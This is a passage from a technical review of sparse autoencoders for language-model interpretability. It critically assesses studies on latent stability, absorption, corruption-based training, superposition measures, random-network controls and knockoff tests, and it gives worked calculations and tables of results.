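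Unstable latents from different runs still span similar subspaces, like the two rotated pairs of directions in the earlier example. The main directions from one run described another run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. This may be because the autoencoders find the same region but divide it differently. In a synthetic test, 80 features pointed in unrestricted directions and 20 shared a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

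This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all the unstable latents in GPT-2. The shared region also has an effective rank of around 60% of the number of dimensions, which is large enough that some of the overlap would occur by chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues also made a dictionary more stable by pooling the latents of several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and training briefly from that starting point. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Training a single autoencoder for longer helped less. The share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

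### Diminishing returns from data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied how much data these dictionaries need. They trained four designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. The reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, often with only 5 million activations. The latents needed much more data to match those of the reference. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

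| Share of latents that match the reference | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, encoder and decoder pair with the same latent | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| BatchTopK, both cosines also at least 0.7 | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| L1, both cosines also at least 0.7 | 28% | 41% | 47% |

A low figure doesn't necessarily mean more data would help, because agreement between two autoencoders trained on all 500 million activations might also be low. Training a second reference autoencoder with a different seed would show how much agreement is possible. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have identical latent numbers, which suggests the runs started from the same weights. If so, agreement between independent runs would probably be lower.

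The number of training steps may also have differed. The paper describes this number as fixed, but also describes using each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. That would give about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million, so part of the improvement could come from the extra steps.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a dictionary trained on a sample and one trained on the full data become identical as both datasets grow, provided that training finds the best solution and all best solutions contain the same features. The second condition fails if a region of activation space can be divided in several equally good ways. In that case, more data alone can't make the dictionaries agree.

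More training data also didn't steadily reduce absorption, and autoencoders trained on less data often had less of it. Training on activations chosen to be far apart, rather than sampled at random, gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction.

### What the reconstruction misses

In the comparison of Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries, the reconstructions missed between 28% and 30% of the variance. Reconstruction error is partly systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict a large fraction of the error vector. Linear functions also predict the error's length accurately, and large autoencoders tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as small ones do.

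Linearly predictable error can arise in simple ways. If an autoencoder shrinks every activation by 10%, the error is 0.1 times the activation. If the dictionary lacks a frequently active direction, the error contains the activation's component along that direction. Linear predictability alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and part of the error is not linearly predictable.

As dictionaries grow, the squared error follows a power law plus a constant. If this trend continues, some error will remain however large the dictionary becomes.

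How well an autoencoder's reconstructions preserve the model's predictions depends on where they are inserted and how the effect is measured. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the block of neurons provides, and their largest, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. An L1 autoencoder that Ghosh and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B recovered over 99%, but it had about 1,300 active latents per token. A high percentage is also easier to reach on the residual stream, because zeroing it does far more damage than zeroing the output of one block.

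Reconstruction errors also matter more in some parts of a model than in others. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that reconstructing attention outputs generally harmed predictions more than reconstructing the residual stream or the outputs of neuron blocks. Reconstructions of the residual stream and neuron block outputs preserved predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in the next three, and gradually better after that.

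### The sparsity setting and the language model

Training different autoencoders on the same language model shows which results depend on the training method. Absorption clearly depends on it, since the Matryoshka loss greatly reduced absorption on the same model and layer, and autoencoders trained on simple synthetic data show absorption without any language model. The number of latents per concept and the share of stable latents also change with the method.

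The first-letter information comes from the language model, and the autoencoder only determined which latent represented it. The linear classifiers detected this information without an autoencoder, and removing it from the "short" latent's direction eliminated that latent's effect on the answer.

Evidence that a latent reflects the model has to come from something the autoencoder was not trained on. Bricken and colleagues found that setting an Arabic latent to zero made Arabic tokens less likely, and that fixing it at a high value shifted the generated text toward Arabic. They also trained an autoencoder on a second language model with different starting weights. Its closest latents had activity correlations with the originals of 0.91 for Arabic script, 0.92 for DNA sequences and 0.85 for base64. These examples were hand-picked, and both models had learned from the same text, so the agreement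 could partly reflect the text. When the researchers shuffled the first model's weights, however, many latents responded only to single tokens, and most of the others made little sense.

Differences between layers are harder to explain. He and colleagues suggest that results are poor in layers 2 to 4 because the model mixes its features more strongly there. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents generally falls in later layers, but some Pythia models don't follow this pattern. In both cases, the autoencoders had the same L0 across layers, even though the number of active features may vary by layer, so a setting that suits one layer may be too sparse for another.

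## Adding corruption to sparse autoencoders for language models

Sparse autoencoders for language models normally train on clean activations. Since 2025, several groups have changed the training inputs or added loss terms that compare codes, hoping to reduce duplicate latents and absorption. Three operations are easy to confuse here. Let $x$ be the activation for a token in ordinary text, and let $r$ be the autoencoder's reconstruction function.

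- One can corrupt the activation to get $\tilde{x}$ and train the autoencoder to output the clean one. The loss is $\|x-r(\tilde{x})\|^2$.
- One can corrupt the text, let the language model process it, and train on the activation $x'$ that results. The loss is $\|x'-r(x')\|^2$.
- One can take two related inputs and add a term to the loss that falls as their codes become more alike.

Corrupting the activations and training the autoencoder to reconstruct the clean ones is denoising in the original sense. Corrupting the text given to the language model is a form of data augmentation, which changes the training data but not the task. The autoencoder's input and target are still the same vector, so a network that copies its input has zero loss and Tweedie's formula does not apply. Corrupting the text can still change the dictionary, because a sparse code cannot reproduce every activation exactly,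 and the training data determine which errors contribute most to the loss.

### Dropout on activations

Pan and colleagues wanted to reduce redundancy. They counted only 85% of the latents in a standard TopK dictionary as unique. In their illustration, two latents respond to words ending in "ing", with interpretation scores of 0.56 and 0.57, while the dictionary has no latent for another feature of the same sentence.

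Their method sets random entries of the activation to zero, which is the masking noise of 2008 under the name dropout. It adds a second reconstruction to the usual TopK loss:

$$L = \|x-r(x)\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}} + \beta\,\|x-r(\tilde{x})\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{aux}}$ is TopK's auxiliary loss. The target of the last term is the clean activation, so this is denoising, although the autoencoder also trains on clean inputs.

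Pan and colleagues tested the method on layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 8 of Pythia-160m. They report that dropout raised feature coverage, semantic volume and effective rank, and improved reconstruction. They also call the latents more interpretable in their abstract, but on their poster they say only that interpretation scores did not get worse.

The poster shows these results only as curves, without numerical values, which makes the gains hard to judge. The effective ranks range from about 78 to 84, so any increase is below roughly 10%. Coverage reaches about a quarter at most, so most reference directions have no close match with or without dropout.

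It is also unclear why dropout would make a dictionary more diverse. The earlier analysis of input noise showed that two latents with identical encoder weights make identical errors, so a second copy does not help average out the noise. A second latent does help if it detects the same feature from different input entries. Noise could therefore replace exact copies with several different detectors of one feature, which would still be redundant.

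Dropout also corrupts large activation entries more than small ones. If each entry of the activation $(10, 1, 1, 1)$ has a 10% chance of becoming zero, the average squared corruption is 10.3, and the first entry accounts for 10 of it. In a layer with a few very large entries, the autoencoder would mostly learn to restore those. Gaussian noise affects all entries equally, so comparing the two would be informative.

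### Masking tokens

Narayanaswamy and colleagues corrupted the text before the language model read it, giving each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "...". They then trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the resulting activations. They reasoned that absorption arises when features often occur together and that masking breaks up these combinations.

They trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 500 million tokens of web text, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 20 on Pythia, masking raised the absorption score (higher is better) from 86.1 to 88.5, while explained variance fell from 72.2% to 71.3%. Results at other settings are mixed, as the table of percentage-point changes shows.

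| Change with masking | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, absorption score | +2.4 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Pythia, explained variance | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Pythia, sparse probing | +2.1 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma, absorption score | +3.8 | +1.4 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemma, explained variance | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Gemma, sparse probing | −0.3 | +4.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

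Narayanaswamy and colleagues also measured SCR and TPP, the two tests that Chanin advises against. Across all five measures, masking improved 14 of 20 scores on Pythia but only 10 of 20 on Gemma. The largest gain was 11.8 points, in SCR on Pythia at an L0 of 160. Only the absorption score on Pythia rose at every L0, although they describe the improvements as consistent.

They also varied the masking rate on Pythia at an L0 of 20. The absorption score rose from 86.1 without masking to 87.4 at a rate of 20%, 88.5 at 30% and 89.6 at 50%. Explained variance fell from 72.2% without masking to 71.9%, 71.3% and 69.5% at the same rates. They chose 30% as a compromise.

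Finally, they trained classifiers on the latents and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the average area under the ROC curve by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma. Classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations still did better.

### Similar codes without corruption

Neighbouring words usually share a topic, even though they differ in grammar. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, used this regularity by training on pairs of adjacent tokens. They reserved 20% of the latents for general content and added a contrastive loss that rewards these latents for having similar values on adjacent tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. If the loss rewarded only similarity, a constant code would minimise it. The remaining 80% of the latents can represent what differs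 between the two tokens.

On the same layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B that Narayanaswamy and colleagues studied, classifiers identified a token's topic and source passage much better from these codes than from BatchTopK or ordinary Matryoshka codes, and its part of speech about as well. This is a clear case of the third operation, and neither activation in a pair is corrupted.

A method presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning needs neither corruption nor pairs of inputs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, penalise latents that divide one feature between them inconsistently across a batch. For each latent $i$, the method finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction. It then adds a penalty

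$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|+\|Z_j\|\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative, and $Z_i$ lists the values of latent $i$ on all inputs in the batch.

To see how this differs from L1, suppose 100 inputs contain a general feature of size 1, and 10 of them also contain a specific feature of size 1 in a perpendicular direction. Under full absorption, the general latent is active on only 90 inputs, and the specific latent has the value $\sqrt{2}$ on the other 10.

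| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 100 + 10 = 110 | 90 + 14.1 = 104.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | 10 + 3.2 = 13.2 | 9.5 + 4.5 = 14.0 |

L1 favours absorption, while the sum of norms favours consistent use of the general latent. The sum alone would still favour a little absorption, and in this example it is lowest when the specific latent absorbs a quarter of the general latent's value. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 pairs of latents that showed absorption and found that 88.1% were past this point, so more absorption would raise the sum. The factor $\rho_i^2$ also helps because it makes the whole penalty zero when the directions are perpendicular.

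The experiment used five autoencoders per method, each trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for absorption. OrtSAE, one of the comparison methods, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of when the latents are active.

| Method | Absorption rate | Average highest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 |
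| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 |

C²R clearly reduces absorption compared with BatchTopK, the method it builds on, and preserves the language model's predictions slightly better than Matryoshka. Its advantage over OrtSAE is within the uncertainty, so most of the benefit may come from pushing decoder directions apart. Pushing them apart could also do harm, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, because a language model may store distinct but related features in similar directions.

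The "consistency" in C²R is between inputs, and it does not guarantee that two training runs learn the same latents. To encourage that, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders in parallel and penalised differences between their dictionaries. They first used synthetic data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions to test whether latents that agree between autoencoders tend to match true features. In two ordinary autoencoders, a latent's similarity to its counterpart correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature. But some runs also contained about 15 latents that agreed closely with their counterparts and matched no true feature. A penalty on disagreement alone could preserve these latents, so Marks and colleagues also restarted runs whose early activity predicted them.

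### Gains and seed variation

Narayanaswamy and colleagues report one score per setting, but the five runs by Jin and colleagues give a rough idea of how much absorption varies between seeds. Judging by the width of Jin and colleagues' intervals, two single Matryoshka runs would have to differ by about 2 percentage points to be distinguishable, and two BatchTopK runs by nearly 8. Variation seems to be larger when absorption is more common. At an L0 of 20 without masking, Narayanaswamy and colleagues found absorption rates of about 14% on Pythia and 9% on Gemma, which lie between Jin and colleagues' rates for Matryoshka and BatchTopK. The gains of 2.4 and 3.8 points could therefore be seed variation. The comparison is approximate because the dictionary sizes, L0 values and exact absorption scores differ.

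The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any one gain. Absorption fell in six of the eight comparisons, all except the two at high L0 on Gemma. On Pythia, it fell further with each increase in the masking rate. Four scores unrelated to the masking rate would fall in that order by chance once in 24 times. A small real effect at low L0 is plausible.

The evidence from sparse probing is weaker. Chanin evaluated one fixed autoencoder repeatedly and found that two scores based on a single latent must differ by at least 3.5 points to be distinguishable, even without variation from training. Judging by the level of its scores, the masking study seems to have used this single-latent test. If it did, only its 4.0-point gain on Gemma is large enough, and the scores at the neighbouring L0 values fell.

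### Broken co-occurrence or different training data

Masking breaks up combinations of words. At a rate of 30%, two given tokens both survive only 49% of the time. This does not directly remove the incentive for the kind of absorption that the test measures, because the test concerns two features of a single token. The word "short" always starts with S, so masking it removes both the "short" feature and the "starts with S" feature.

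A change in the training data could explain part of the result. About 30% of the training activations now belong to the token "...", unless the researchers exclude them, and the rest come from damaged text. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per token (L0), so if the "..." positions used 10 latents each and the average was 20, the other tokens would use about 24. Absorption falls as L0 rises, and interpolating between the Pythia results at 20 and 40 suggests that this increase alone would produce roughly half of the gain. The drop in explained variance is evidence against this explanation, since a higher L0 should improve reconstruction, although training on damaged text could offset that improvement. Measuring L0 on ordinary text would show whether it rose.

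Changing the training data can shift absorption scores by a few points without any corruption. Ghosh and colleagues trained seven L1 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with the same settings, varying only how many activations they used and how they chose them. Absorption scores ranged from 92.1 to 97.1. Choosing activations that were far apart raised the average activation length by up to 29%, but it improved the absorption score at only one of the three dataset sizes and lowered it at the other two.

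*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies Dream and LLaDA, language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, so masked text is their normal input. In TopK autoencoders trained on activations from all masking levels, latent values varied by less than 15% between levels. Masking text during autoencoder training matches how these models work, but for Pythia and Gemma it makes the training data less like their normal input.

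### Weak but real features

An active latent passes noise from the input into the reconstruction, so representing a weak feature may increase the error. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.5$ and weights of length 1, a latent for a feature of strength 0.4 removes a squared error of 0.16 but adds about 0.25.

Pan and colleagues' loss offers some protection because its first term contains no noise. With $\beta=1$, the same latent gains 0.16 on the clean input and loses 0.09 on the corrupted one, so it is still worth having. In general, the cutoff is $\sigma\sqrt{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. This calculation ignores the limit on active latents and assumes Gaussian noise, which dropout noise is not, but it shows why the weight of the clean term matters.

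Token masking may remove a different group of features. At a masking rate of 30%, a five-token phrase stays intact only 17% of the time, so features that depend on the whole phrase become about six times rarer in the training data. A dictionary with only 4,096 latents may then drop them. The lower explained variance at high masking rates is consistent with this, but training on masked text could also lower it without removing any features.

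*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to 50%, most sharply in narrow ones. The proposed reason is that the networks stored important features redundantly, which left less room for others. These networks were solving parity problems and were not sparse autoencoders, so the result shows only that noise can remove features a network would otherwise store.

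Most of the unstable latents in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* are rarely active, so a method that discards rare features could make a dictionary look more stable even if some of the discarded features were real.

### A control experiment

Five versions of the same autoencoder would separate most of these explanations.

| Version | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean activation | The same activation |
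| Denoising | Corrupted activation | Clean activation |
| Augmentation | Corrupted activation | The same corrupted activation |
| Masked text | Activation from masked text | The same activation |
| Masked-text denoising | Activation from masked text | Activation for the same token in the original text |

The denoising and augmentation versions receive identical inputs, so any difference between them comes from the clean target. Vincent and colleagues ran a similar control on images in 2010 and found that the clean target mattered. The last two versions make the same comparison for masked text, and both should leave out the "..." positions. A sixth version could train on clean activations selected to match the lengths and token frequencies of the masked ones. If it reduced absorption as much as masking does, the changes in length and token frequency would be enough to explain the gain.

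Each version needs at least five seeds, the same number of training steps and the same L0 on ordinary text. All the main tests should also use ordinary text.

Researchers could test whether corruption removes real features by repeating the experiment on synthetic data with known features of different strengths and frequencies. If corruption only removes duplicates, the uniqueness score should rise without any loss of weak or rare features. If it removes real features, F1 should fall first for weak features under activation noise and for rare features under masking.

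For a language model, the best available reference is a set of latents that reappear in nearly all training runs without corruption. Researchers could check which of these latents have no counterpart after training with corruption, then remove them from a dictionary trained without it and measure how much worse the model's predictions get.

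## What sparse autoencoders can show about superposition

Researchers often treat a successful sparse autoencoder as evidence that the network it was trained on uses superposition. The argument has three steps:

1. A dictionary with many more latents than the layer has dimensions reconstructs the layer's activations well, with only a few latents active at a time.
2. Many latents have a recognisable meaning, and changing one of them changes the network's behaviour in the way its meaning predicts.
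3. The network therefore represents the features that the latents stand for. Since there are more latents than dimensions, it must store them in superposition.

The one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied provides strong evidence of superposition. Its layer has 512 neurons, and 3,636 of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary fired on at least one token in a million. If each of those latents represented a separate feature, the layer would store about seven features per neuron. Raising the Arabic latent's activation also shifted the generated text towards Arabic, which the autoencoder's training did not guarantee.

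Such experiments are good evidence that the network uses some of the directions in the dictionary. But superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and researchers have tested only a small share of latents this way. A layer with 512 neurons could store a few hundred features at right angles to each other without superposition. Showing superposition doesn't require a complete count, because three separate features in one plane would be enough. Researchers would still have to show that these are three features rather than three values of a single two-dimensional feature.

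### Why an overcomplete fit is weak evidence

The person who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses the number of latents and controls how many are active, so the code will be overcomplete and sparse whatever the activations are like.

Suppose the activations are points in a plane, scattered evenly in every direction around the origin. No direction is special, so there are no sparse features to find. Now give the dictionary $m$ evenly spaced directions and allow one active latent per point. A point at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest direction keeps a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of its squared length. Averaging over all angles between $-\pi/m$ and $\pi/m$ gives

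$$\text{variance explained} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{m}$$

| Latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 82% |
| 8 | 95% |
| 16 | 98.7% |
| 32 | 99.7% |

Eight latents in two dimensions explain 95% of the variance with an L0 of 1. If neighbouring points come from similar inputs, each latent will also have a consistent description.

Covering every direction becomes much harder as the number of dimensions grows, so a good fit with few active latents in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions shows that the activations have some structure. That structure could be superposition, but it could also be a few dominant directions or a curved surface.

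### An entropy-based measure

In December 2025, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues proposed a way to calculate the amount of superposition from the codes of a sparse autoencoder, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They first work out each latent's share of all activity over a large sample of inputs:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

Here $z_{i,s}$ is the value of latent $i$ on input $s$. The effective number of features $F$ is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and the superposition measure $\psi$ divides it by the number of neurons $N$:

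$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If $F$ latents share the activity equally, the formula returns $F$, and unequal shares give a lower number. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the number of neurons that the layer would need to represent its features without interference, so they take a $\psi$ above 1 as a sign of superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and four latents with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.28, so $F = 3.60$ and $\psi = 1.80$. Now suppose a larger dictionary splits the first latent into two with shares of 0.2 each. $F$ rises to 4.75 and $\psi$ to 2.37, although the network is the same.

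The measure can also be too low. If three features share two neurons but one accounts for 90% of the activity and the others for 5% each, $F$ is 1.48 and $\psi$ is 0.74, which is below 1 even though the layer has superposition. The measure is too high for the evenly scattered points, whose eight-latent dictionary has $F=8$ and $\psi=4$ without any features in superposition.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, each with 20 features and five neurons, at different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values from the models' weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 latents on the activations alone. The autoencoders' estimates correlated with the reference values at 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure can rank networks whose features are directions, but the correlation could be high even if the absolute values were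 wrong.

The researchers also studied small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, hoping to check the measure at different levels of superposition. When they compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, $\psi$ rose to about 1 and stopped there. Compressing them further made the transformers fail at their tasks. The researchers suggest this is probably because the features in such tasks are not sparse enough for superposition to work.

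### How the estimate depends on the autoencoder

Bereska and colleagues tested how dictionary size affects the estimate $F$ in a network with 64 hidden neurons that computes parities (whether the sum of a few bits is odd or even). With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the number of neurons. With a coefficient of 0.01, $F$ kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting. With a coefficient of 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

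A plateau is reassuring, but someone still has to choose the penalty, and there is no known correct count for a language model against which to check that choice. For one layer of Pythia-70M, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. Both imply a lot of superposition, but they differ by almost a factor of two. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks analysed with the same settings.

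### Superposition and adversarial vulnerability

Their main comparison concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition might make networks vulnerable to these inputs, because an attacker could exploit the interference between features. If so, adversarial training, in which a network learns from such examples, should reduce superposition.

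Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction with fully connected and convolutional networks trained on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial training had no uniform effect on $F$:

- In networks that distinguished only two classes, $F$ rose to as much as twice its original value.
- With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, most of all in early layers.
- Networks with eight hidden units lost effective features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes.
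- In a ResNet-18 image classifier, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while $F$ grew up to fourfold in the deepest layers.

They concluded that networks add defensive features when they have spare capacity and discard features when they don't. The results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, at least as measured by $F$. The results don't show whether superposition makes a network vulnerable, because no experiment changed superposition directly and then measured robustness.

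The autoencoder could also account for part of the change. All the autoencoders in these experiments used an L1 coefficient of 0.1. If adversarial training makes activations larger, the same coefficient removes a smaller fraction of each latent, and more weak latents can stay active. Some results remained unexplained, such as cases where mild adversarial training raised $F$ and stronger training lowered it.

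### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If interpretable latents come from what a network has learned, they should be rare in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on each model and on several altered versions:

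- Two versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of them kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.
- Another had the model's actual starting weights, from before any training.
- A control kept the trained weights but received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that its input had no consistent meaning.

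A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens in new texts activated those latents. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and random models, and often much worse for the control. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one on interpretability.

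The latents themselves differed between the random and trained models. Some in the random models were for single words, such as "trainers", "papers" and "small". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while latents in the random models stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain.

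Random models can have such latents because superposition may already exist in the input. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, each with its own embedding, while Pythia-70M has only 512 dimensions. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse and the columns of $D$ are the token directions, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse code with new directions. An autoencoder that finds these directions describes real superposition, but it is superposition of the vocabulary, and the network did not have to learn it. Heap and colleagues also found that passing data through a small random network could make the data easier to describe sparsely, so the architecture may contribute too.

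Researchers who replied to the first version of the paper accepted the results but blamed the scoring method. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that latents for a single token are the easiest kind to explain, so they inflate the scores of random models. The commenter also pointed to a latent that tracks a token's position in the text, which they would not expect to find in a random transformer. The thread also quotes Bricken and colleagues on a similar random-weights control they ran in 2023.

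Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say they don't claim autoencoders fail to find learned features. Their result is a strong objection to relying on average interpretability scores, but it counts much less against individual latents whose meaning goes beyond a single token.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A second control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

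- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The last column is the score on RAVEL, the fact-editing test.

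| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the restricted versions match trained autoencoders, and that current tests therefore aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

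"Match" is too strong, partly because no single restricted version did well on everything. The abstract compares 0.69 with 0.72 for probing and 0.73 with 0.72 for editing, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained versions explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three training runs per version, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

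The probing gaps are also larger with five latents than with one, but the significance tests did not cover the five-latent results. When Chanin repeatedly scored one fixed autoencoder, the single-latent scores varied about three times as much as the five-latent scores, so the five-latent test is better at detecting small differences.

The restrictions leave a lot of room for learning. Probing uses only the encoder, which the frozen-decoder version trains freely, so the frozen encoder is a fairer baseline. It trails by 0.08 with one latent and 0.12 with five. A soft-frozen latent can also be strongly aligned with a real feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the soft-frozen decoder's directions have practically no chance of reaching any given feature's direction exactly. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature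 perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, barely better than that. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the test provides little evidence there.

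Their synthetic experiment is stronger evidence against the inference from reconstruction. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and all equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK found three. TopK found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. When feature frequencies varied widely, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones. Superposition was present in both cases, but most of the dictionaries misidentified the superposed features.

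Counting the latents that affect a network's output does not solve the problem. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports 328 such latents for a trained autoencoder and 3,040 for the same autoencoder with a random encoder. The random encoder activated nearly all the latents, and each active latent still added a meaningful decoder direction to the output.

Learned latents do clearly better than random dictionaries on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) studies pairing equivalent entries from different collections, such as two biomedical vocabularies. It compares learned latents with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, giving rare latents more weight in both. On the biomedical tasks, the learned latents scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, and the random dictionary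 did worse than the original activations, so sparsity alone can't explain the result.

### Knockoff tests for false discoveries

A researcher who searches tens of thousands of latents for one related to, say, sentiment will find some that correlate with it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting false discoveries:

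1. For each latent, generate an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no further connection to the labels.
2. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the latents and the copies together, with an L1 penalty on its weights.
3. For each latent $j$, compute $W_j$, the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
4. Select the latents with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

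$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

For an irrelevant latent, the original and the copy are equally likely to have the larger weight. The number of strongly negative $W_j$ therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false discoveries. The threshold is chosen to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from an autoencoder for Pythia-70M and tested them on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 latents had a $W_j$ of $-0.158$ or less, since 12 would have given a ratio of $13/129$, just above 0.1.

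Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of the latents carry genuine information about the task and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but doesn't limit missed ones, and a real latent for commas or film titles should fail a test about sentiment. The guarantee on false discoveries also assumes that the copies come from the true distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which fits poorly when many values are exactly zero.

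Knockoffs are useful for filtering claims that a latent is related to a concept. They test for a statistical link between the latent and the labels, so they can't show that the language model uses the latent. The 129 selected latents also don't establish superposition, because there are fewer of them than the model's 512 dimensions.

### Circles and other features with several dimensions

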